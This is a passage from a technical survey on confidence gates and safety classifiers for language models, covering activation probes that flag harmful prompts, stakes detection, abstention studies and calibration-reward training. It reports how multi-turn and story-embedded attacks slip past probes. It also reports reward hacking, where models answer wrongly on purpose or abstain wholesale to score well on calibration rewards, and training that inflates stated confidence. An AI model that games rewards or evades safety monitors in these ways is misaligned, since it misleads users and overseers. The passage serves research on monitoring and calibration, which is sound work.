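As prompts get longer, averaging over all tokens fails first because the harmless tokens soon outnumber the harmful ones. Attention weighting works on longer prompts, but at 900,000 tokens even the large weights it puts on the harmful request add up to only 1.6% of the total. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe to learn larger weights. The score of the highest-scoring window does not depend on the length of the rest of the prompt.

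But with a maximum, a harmless prompt also has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one high score. The next table shows both problems. The long prompts in these tests contained up to about a million tokens, and the probes were trained only on shorter prompts unless otherwise marked.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Test error |
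|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Maximum probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
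| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed 99% of the long attacks, and the attention probe missed 88%. Maximum pooling caught nearly all of them but flagged 8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of those prompts. The rolling window missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, because low scores on neighbouring tokens can offset a stray high score on one token. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but raised the training cost 22-fold, because the hidden states no longer fit in the processors' memory.

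The choice of pooling affected test error far more than the random starting point in training did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. Picking the best start instead of the median one typically reduced the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. Its final design also relied on maxima, and its test error of 2.53% was statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's.

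None of these designs solves the problem of attackers who adapt. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had embedded in a story. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

### How to rank the classifiers

The test error in the last column is a weighted average of nine error rates e_i:

test error = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i.

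According to the paper, the test errors use the same weights that Kramár and colleagues use to choose thresholds, including a weight of 5 for missed attacks. But the published errors match a weight of 2, to within rounding. A weight of 5 would raise the selected probe's error from 2.64% to 4.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.04% to 3.1%.

In the table, a variant of the selected probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro, although the paper's text also describes it as outperforming all the language models. With a weight of 5, it would overtake Pro but not Flash. The safest conclusion is that the best probes come close to a prompted language model on this mix of tests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

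### Deferring the doubtful cases

Kramár and colleagues propose a cascade with two thresholds. A probe classifies the cases it scores below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a prompted Gemini model classifies those in between.

This differs from Anthropic's cascade, where a high probe score always leads to a second check. Relying on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low saves compute on obvious attacks, but leaves its most confident false alarms uncorrected. The Gemini model's verdict also replaces the probe's score, while Anthropic combines the probe's score with the result of the second check.

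Kramár and colleagues found the lowest error when they deferred about 8% of test cases from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was better than using either alone. Even a cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. Deferring more than about 8% of cases made the results worse, which suggests that the probe is more accurate than Flash when the probe's score is extreme.

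However, the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best settings using the test results, which slightly favours the cascade. The 8% also comes from a test set full of attacks and near-attacks, so the share could be quite different on ordinary traffic.

### Estimating stakes instead of wrongdoing

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. The user in such a conversation may have done nothing wrong, such as someone who asks for medical advice or reports dangerous negligence on a building site. Refusing to answer would usually be wrong, and it would be better to check the answer more carefully.

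A stakes estimate could also set the error penalty L in the abstention rule, making the gate stricter on high-stakes questions. McKenzie and colleagues tested only how well probes detect the stakes, so how much this would help is unknown.

The researchers had GPT-4o write the training conversations in two steps, first a situation and then a message that someone might send in it, because when they asked for messages directly, particular words made the stakes too easy to guess. They then removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise by words such as "minor" or "trivial". The tests used six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers again left out the ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier than it would be in real use.

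The best probes, on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with about 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user.

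Attention pooling beat mean pooling by a small margin here, and by a larger one in Google's tests. Signs of high stakes usually appear throughout a conversation, so averaging loses less information than it does when a long file contains one harmful request. Reading only the last token consistently worked poorly.

Adding a few examples from the intended setting to the synthetic training data improved the probes considerably. Thirty-two examples already helped, and with more, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama 70B. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the language models the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probes. In a five-week project in early 2026, Ivan Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian, which was absent from the training data, and the mean AUROC fell by only about 0.01 on two smaller models.

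McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade that sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned Llama 8B worked as well as sending all of them. They used the median because the probe's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not identify the uncertain cases.

This method relies on exactly half the conversations in the test sets being high-stakes. If only one in a hundred were high-stakes, the median score would fall among ordinary conversations, and the language model would receive those instead of the highest-scoring ones. A deployed version would need thresholds on the score itself, chosen using realistic traffic, as in the Google and Anthropic systems.

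Despite the filtering, single words could change the probe's rating. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency". In other hand-written tests, the probe missed dangerous requests when they included humour or ethical-sounding language, or when they followed an innocent request about travel plans.

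## Do models act on their own confidence without an added gate?

Every gate described so far applies its threshold outside the model, but chat models also decline some questions without one. If a model abstains whenever its own confidence is low, an added gate only has to adjust the confidence threshold, but if it abstains mainly because of a prompt's wording or an unfamiliar name, the gate has to determine most of the time whether the model should answer.

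Kumaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B act on their own confidence. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones, and ran four phases. In Phase 1 they measured each model's confidence, and in Phase 2 they let the model abstain. In Phase 3, which they ran only on Gemma, they changed the model's confidence by intervening on its internals. In Phase 4 they told the model which confidence threshold to use.

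### Abstaining when unsure

In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of four answers, and GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. Kumaran and colleagues used the probability of the chosen answer, corrected by temperature scaling, as the model's confidence. Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right.

Phase 1 measured confidence before any mention of abstaining, so that confidence cannot be a by-product of the decision to abstain. It was still the best predictor of that decision. In a logistic regression, its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the question's wording and topic, or how easily a search of Wikipedia found relevant text.

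In the fitted curve, GPT-4o abstains half the time at a confidence of about 77%. This figure depends on what else the regression includes. With confidence alone, the reported coefficients give 56% (2.746/4.871). Abstention also falls gradually as confidence rises. Even if the halfway point is 77%, the model would still abstain about a quarter of the time at 97% confidence.

A link this loose between confidence and abstention makes a poor gate. The table gives the results as counts per 1,000 questions and scores them with the abstention rule's points, where L is the penalty for an error.

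| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points, L = 1 | Points, L = 2 | Points, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 | 274 | −89 | −452 |
| Allowed to abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 | 166 | 32 | −102 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By abstaining on 566 questions, GPT-4o avoided 229 wrong answers but gave up 337 right ones. Abstaining on the same number at random would have removed about 205 wrong answers and 361 right ones, so its choices were only slightly better than chance. Allowing abstention scores best when a wrong answer loses between about 1.5 and 2.2 points. Below that range, forcing an answer to every question scores higher, and above it, never answering does.

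### Changing the confidence from inside

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it if something else causes both. Phase 3 tested this with activation steering, which adds a vector to Gemma's hidden states. If the vector represents confidence, adding it should make the model abstain less, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

To build the vector, Kumaran and colleagues computed a margin for each question:

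m = (probability of the most likely answer) − (probability of abstaining).

The steering vector is the difference between two averages of Gemma's hidden states at the prompt's last token. One average is over 25 questions that Gemma answered correctly with a high margin, and the other is over 25 that it answered correctly with a low margin. The vector was scaled to 3% of the typical length of a hidden state, multiplied by a strength of up to 2, and added at one layer at a time.

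On 500 other questions, unsteered Gemma abstained 28% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, so the additional answers given there must have been right about half the time. Steering changed Gemma's willingness to answer much more than its choice of which questions to answer.

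Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis to study how the vector worked. This method estimates how much the treatment changes an intermediate quantity and how much that quantity changes the outcome when the treatment is fixed. The product of the two is the part of the effect that runs through the intermediate quantity. Each unit of steering strength raised the margin by 0.11, and each unit of margin lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product is about −0.55 after rounding, or 67% of the total effect of −0.82. Another 26% came from a change in the decision rule, which made Gemma less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence. Some direct effect remained, and the shares do not add up to exactly 100% because the outcome is on a log-odds scale. The result held after controlling for difficulty.

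The 67% is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always output the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin m was negative, and the intermediate quantity is the change in m. Anything that makes Gemma abstain less must therefore raise m, even a vector that only suppresses the abstention option.

### Confidence or readiness to answer?

The same doubt applies to the vector, which may represent the decision to abstain as well as confidence. In the low-margin group, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 29% and abstaining 27%. In the high-margin group, the averages were 64% and 12%. The vector therefore points from cases where Gemma nearly abstained to cases where it clearly favoured an answer.

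Kumaran and colleagues argue that a steering vector should come from the setting where it is applied, because that is where confidence feeds into the decision. They also used only correct answers and balanced the option numbers, so the vector does not reflect accuracy or a preference for option 3. These precautions rule out some alternative explanations, but the vector could still encode abstention.

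In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model first answers a question and rates its confidence. It learns only afterwards that it can either commit to the answer, which a fictitious user will then see, or replace it with "I don't know". A linear probe on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

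The models' stated confidence also predicted abstention better than correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. The probabilities of the answer tokens showed no reliable difference between the two.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts errors even if it contained only evidence about correctness. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 70%, for example, stated confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however badly it predicted errors. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that do not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Token probabilities do not capture all the information a model has computed about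 its answer, but if the remainder were mostly evidence of correctness that they miss, it should have predicted correctness too.

Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along a direction specific to verbal confidence, taken from the model's state before the abstention prompt, and this changed how often the model abstained. This partly answers the objection, because the direction was not derived from the probability of abstaining. However, the state it was taken from already predicts very well whether the model will abstain. The causal evidence therefore suggests that an internal readiness to answer controls abstention, and that this readiness is only loosely related to being right.

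A probe trained on the model's own abstentions can reach an AUROC above 0.9 and still reproduce the model's mistakes about what it knows. To avoid this, the labels need to record whether the answers were correct.

Another weak point is that the Phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised the model to be safe rather than sorry, although every question had a correct option. A model may have abstained because it judged all four options wrong, rather than because it was unsure which one was right. Phase 4 dropped that warning and described abstaining as asking an oracle for advice, and confidence still predicted abstention. Kumaran's follow-up also tested a prompt without the cautionary wording. The models abstained less, but the difference between stated confidence and token probabilities remained.

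The four original models are also old, and none reasoned at length before answering. Kumaran's follow-up included four models that do, among them Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Their stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations. The evidence for these four models is only correlational, because the steering experiments cover just Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

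### Features for familiar names

Models can also abstain because they do not recognise what the question is about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for a signal of this recognition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts.

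Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" direction made the model abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced abstention, and adding the "known" direction reduced it slightly.

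The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant. The chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to abstaining. The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall by reducing how strongly later attention heads attend to the name when they retrieve facts about it.

Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the hidden state, whereas the Phase 3 interventions on Gemma 3 used vectors at most 6% of its length. A vector that large can produce behaviour that the feature would not cause at its normal strength. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

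Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, appears to contain a related circuit. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks it something, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress that group. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked the same about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. Artificially activating the "known answer" features makes it name a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

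The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Its features for familiar names were active, which may have suppressed the default response. But the circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

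### Detecting a problem and answering anyway

A signal inside a model may have little influence on what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in the chat version of Gemma 2B, that is more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions where the model answered instead of abstaining.

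Llama 3.1 8B shows a larger gap on SelfAware, a set of 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions. A linear probe on a middle layer separates the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97% (the average of its accuracy on each kind). Yet the model abstains on only 24% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27% of the answerable ones.

This comparison overstates how much information about answerability the model has but does not use. The answerable questions come from existing quiz datasets, while the others include hypothetical and subjective questions written separately, so the probe may partly detect a difference in style. A thoughtful reply to a subjective question is also not necessarily a mistake. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

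Researchers usually test whether a model acts on its internal confidence by steering, which means shifting the model's activations along a chosen direction. Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers this way and failed. Their direction may accompany errors without causing them, or the intervention may have been too crude, and their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

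The study by Roy and colleagues also leaves open whether the same push could make a model abstain. It counted only a factually correct answer as a success, so changing a wrong name to "I don't know" would have counted as a failure. Six of the seven models had no chat training, and so had not learned to decline questions. A model can also abstain without knowing the missing fact, which it would need to correct an error. The results of Roy and colleagues and of Kumaran and colleagues are therefore compatible.

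### Following a stated threshold

A gate also has to use the right threshold for the stakes. Phase 4 tested whether models can apply a threshold given in the prompt. They were told to silently rate the probability that their answer was right and to abstain if that probability was below T%, with T ranging from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and its Phase 1 confidence mattered about as much as the instruction. But it did not apply the threshold as stated. If c is its confidence in per cent, the fitted threshold at which it abstained half the time was

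T₅₀ = 1.80c − 97.6.

If a model followed the instruction exactly, the threshold at which it abstained half the time (T₅₀) would equal its confidence (c). GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46% when it was 80% confident, and at a threshold close to zero when it was 54% confident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the stated threshold was 10%. The questions had four options, so the most probable answer always had a probability of at least 25%, and a model that followed the 10% threshold would never have abstained.

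Among the other models, confidence had 1.49 times the weight of the threshold in Qwen, 1.05 times in DeepSeek and 0.66 times in Gemma. Gemma had barely responded to the original prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at T = 100. Its result therefore shows only that Gemma can respond to a threshold when the wording is favourable.

More recent models also respond poorly when a prompt states the penalty for an error and leaves them to work out the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose, even when told to use their confidence to decide. Wang and colleagues then replaced these decisions by applying the threshold L/(1 + L) to the models' stated confidence.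 The table shows four of the models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores adjust for the size of the penalty, and never answering earns zero.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions consistent with the rule | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
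| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case. A penalty of 10 justifies answering only above 91% confidence, but the model answered most questions while stating about 50%. Applying the threshold outside the model recovers most of the resulting loss. Even with this external rule, all ten models scored below zero because their stated confidence was much too high, with expected calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to act on it, though on this benchmark the estimates were poor as well.

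Moon's experiments distinguish whether models are willing to abstain from whether they use the threshold. They cover 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. The prompts used the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. A model should then answer only if its probability of being right is above t. Half the prompts also told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

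| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line of formatting raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered it. Abstention had little room to rise from 93% with the formatting line, but that cannot explain why it fell from 24% to 19% without the line. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed probability estimate. This happened on 13.5% of the questions on average and on up to 40% for one version.

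Poor estimates alone do not explain this behaviour. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a measure where following the threshold exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers, so including a question and answer seems to interfere. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with a supplied probability, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

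The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so Moon's results for small models do not carry over directly. But a high abstention rate alone does not show that a model follows the rule, so an evaluation has to vary the threshold and check which questions the model stops answering.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. In a separate chat, each model judged whether its answer was correct, and Moon recalibrated the resulting probability on labelled answers. At t = 0.5, which corresponds to L = 1, the models answered 46% of the questions with this external gate and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt instead, they answered 7% and got 82% of those right. Scores averaged about 0.18 points per question with the gate and 0.05 with the prompt. At t = 0.75, the two methods showed no clear difference.

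That comparison used labels from the test questions. When Moon calibrated the gate on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the gated model answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75. It scored about 0.28 points per question less than the "I abstain" prompt and also scored less than a system that never answers.

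## Can training make a model state its confidence and abstain?

Prompts rarely make a model follow a threshold, likely in part because training rewarded answers regardless of how unsure the model was. A different reward could teach the model to state a confidence that an outside rule can use, or to apply the threshold on its own.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

By the abstention rule, a model should always guess when errors carry no penalty, and Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks are graded this way. Even when the probability p of being right is 1%, guessing earns 0.01 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Deducting a point for wrong answers doesn't help if the grader also counts an abstention as wrong, because guessing then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is higher than the −1 for abstaining whenever p is above 0.

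Reinforcement learning that gives one point per right answer can train abstention out of a model. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, used HotpotQA questions, each of which comes with ten documents, two of them relevant. They removed two documents per question, and for a third of the questions these were the two relevant ones. On that third, Google's small Gemma 4 E2B abstained 42% of the time before training and 0.3% afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 9% to 17%, so guessing earned more points, but its average stated confidence rose from 60% to 98%.

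### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

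If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c².

The derivative with respect to c is 2p − 2c, which is zero at c = p. The second derivative is −2, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being correct. Stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, stating 30% or 90% scores 0.27, and stating 100% scores 0.20. Stating a confidence c instead of p always lowers the average score by (c − p)².

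A model that honestly states its probability p of being correct receives an average reward of p². This rises with p, so the reward also encourages the model to find better answers. If the reward depended only on correctness, a model that is right 60% of the time would average 0.6 whatever confidence it stated, so nothing would discourage it from always claiming 100%.

### When a wrong answer pays

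A model can achieve perfect calibration by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them. RLCR gives such an answer a reward of zero, which is less than p², the expected reward for an answer that has probability p of being correct and is given with confidence p. Some similar rewards make deliberately wrong answers the best strategy.

The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under four reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0 in every row, so a negative number means the model gets a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose than for trying.

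| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Squared error only | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |

The log score adds ln c to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − c) to the reward for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model that tries to answer correctly should still state p, its probability of being right. But at 10% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30, while a wrong one gets ln 0.9 = −0.11. The model does better by deliberately answering wrongly, and Tan and colleagues calculate that this holds whenever p is below about 0.65.

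Giving the log score less weight lowers that limit but never removes it. The logarithm falls without bound as c approaches zero, so at some low confidence the penalty on a correct answer exceeds the point for correctness. Keeping c above that level prevents this. Tan and colleagues set the lowest possible confidence to 1/202 and the weight to 1/ln 202, about 0.19, and found no sign of models giving up. The squared error is bounded, but it is safe only if its weight is no larger than that of correctness, which is why the second row of the table fails.

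### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained small models with these rewards and others. The next table shows the results for Qwen 3 4B on the HotpotQA questions with missing documents. Abstentions counted as wrong answers, and a second language model judged which replies were abstentions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5% | 0.435 | 0.76 | 13.3% |
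| Correctness only | 43.7% | 0.377 | 0.74 | 2.8% |
| RLCR | 41.7% | 0.152 | 0.78 | 12.5% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 37.0% | 0.130 | 0.85 | 29.2% |
| Correctness plus log score | 33.3% | 0.090 | 0.88 | 39.6% |
| Squared error only | 1.0% | 0.007 | 0.98 | 94.5% |

The model in the last row has the best calibration error and AUROC, but it is useless because it abstains on about 94% of the questions and is almost always wrong. It states a confidence near zero, which makes it well calibrated. Anyone who trains for calibration therefore also needs to report accuracy and abstention rates.

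Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR cut calibration error by more than half and lowered accuracy by two points. The model abstained about as often as it did before training. A likely reason is that RLCR gives very little reward for guesses that are unlikely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.10 when only correctness is rewarded.

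The two rewards in the middle made the model abstain selectively. Under the log score, it abstained on 7% of the questions that still had both relevant documents and on 66% of those that had neither. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, because every question has a correct answer and gibberish would get the same reward as "I don't know".

Yet some of this abstention is what a gate is meant to produce. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention earns nothing, the correctness-only model scores about −98 per 1,000 questions and the RLCR model −42. Doubling the squared error raises the score to +32, and using the log score raises it to +61. The comparison is a little unfair to RLCR, because a threshold on stated confidence could still filter its answers.

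The incentive to give up does not always change a model's behaviour. When trained with the log score, Qwen 2.5 3B fell to 0% accuracy on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems. With the same reward and dataset, Qwen 3 4B reached 79%, the highest accuracy of any reward tested. Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference, so a developer using such a reward has to watch for a collapse in accuracy during training.

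RLCR was also less well calibrated on hard questions than on average. On BigMath, another set of maths problems, Qwen 2.5 3B reached about 67% accuracy whether it was trained with RLCR or rewarded for correctness alone. RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.317 to 0.024 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.82. But the RLCR model's stated confidence was 9 points too low on the easy third of the problems and 19 points too high on the hard third, where it was right 31% of the time. A gate based on these confidence scores would let through too many answers to hard problems.

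### Averaging over every threshold

RLCR's formula also follows from the abstention rule. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, start with a user who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t. They score a right answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which is higher than the score for abstaining exactly when p is above t.

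The model does not know t. It states a confidence c, and a rule outside it passes the answer if c is at least t. Averaging the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 1 dt + ∫ᶜ¹ (2t − 1) dt = c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²

wrong answer: ∫₀ᶜ (−1) dt + ∫ᶜ¹ (2t − 1) dt = −c + (c − c²) = −c².

Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², this is exactly the RLCR reward.

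The derivation also shows why a model does best by stating its true chance of being correct: setting c = p produces the right decision at every threshold. If the model states 90% when its true chance is 60%, the rule passes the answer to users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, who should not have received it. The loss at each of those thresholds t is 2(t − 0.6), and adding these up over the range gives 0.09, the same (c − p)² as before.

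Weighting the thresholds differently produces a different reward. Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a logarithmic reward. They cut the range off just short of both ends, which keeps the penalty bounded. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that favours both honest confidence and best effort is a weighted average of this kind, apart from constants added to the rewards for right and wrong answers. Choosing such a reward therefore means deciding which users' thresholds matter most.

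Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on maths problems and measured how much abstention improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of competition-style problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5, then a leading model. With natural logarithms, the ratio grew 2.2-fold for the small model and 1.2-fold for GPT-5. Each improvement is relative to the model's own starting ratio, so the small model did not necessarily make fewer errors. The small model also matched the calibration error of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA without any training on factual questions, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

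### One threshold or many?

A simpler approach is to train the model to abstain without stating its confidence. The TruthRL method gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the abstention rule, this builds a threshold of 0.5 into the model. A hospital that needs a threshold of 0.9 would have to train another model with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, instead vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. The model produces several answers to each question. If five of six are wrong, abstaining earns about +0.44, and if five are right, it earns −0.44. This discourages needless abstention, but the trained model still has no setting for the user to adjust.

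Wu and colleagues tried to add such a setting by putting the threshold in the prompt. They drew a new threshold t for each training example, told the model the penalty for an error, t/(1 − t), and rewarded it accordingly. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, where it should always answer.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced much of the failure to a step in the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the reply.

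Suppose six of eight replies abstain and two are wrong. Abstentions get a reward of 0, and wrong answers get −1 at t = 0.5 or −9 at t = 0.9. After the division by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are +0.58 for abstentions and −1.73 for wrong answers in both cases, so the ninefold larger penalty has no effect. The same cancellation occurs in any group with only two different rewards. Groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would preserve some of the difference, but they were rare.

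The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few strict examples can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and raises b gradually from 0 to 1. At t = 0.9, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −9 at the start of training, and 0.1 and −0.9 at the end. The model should answer above the same threshold throughout. With b fixed at 0, abstention fluctuated sharply during training, and with b fixed at 1, the model never learned to distinguish between the thresholds.

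When the researchers raised the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but its accuracy was still short of the 90% requested.

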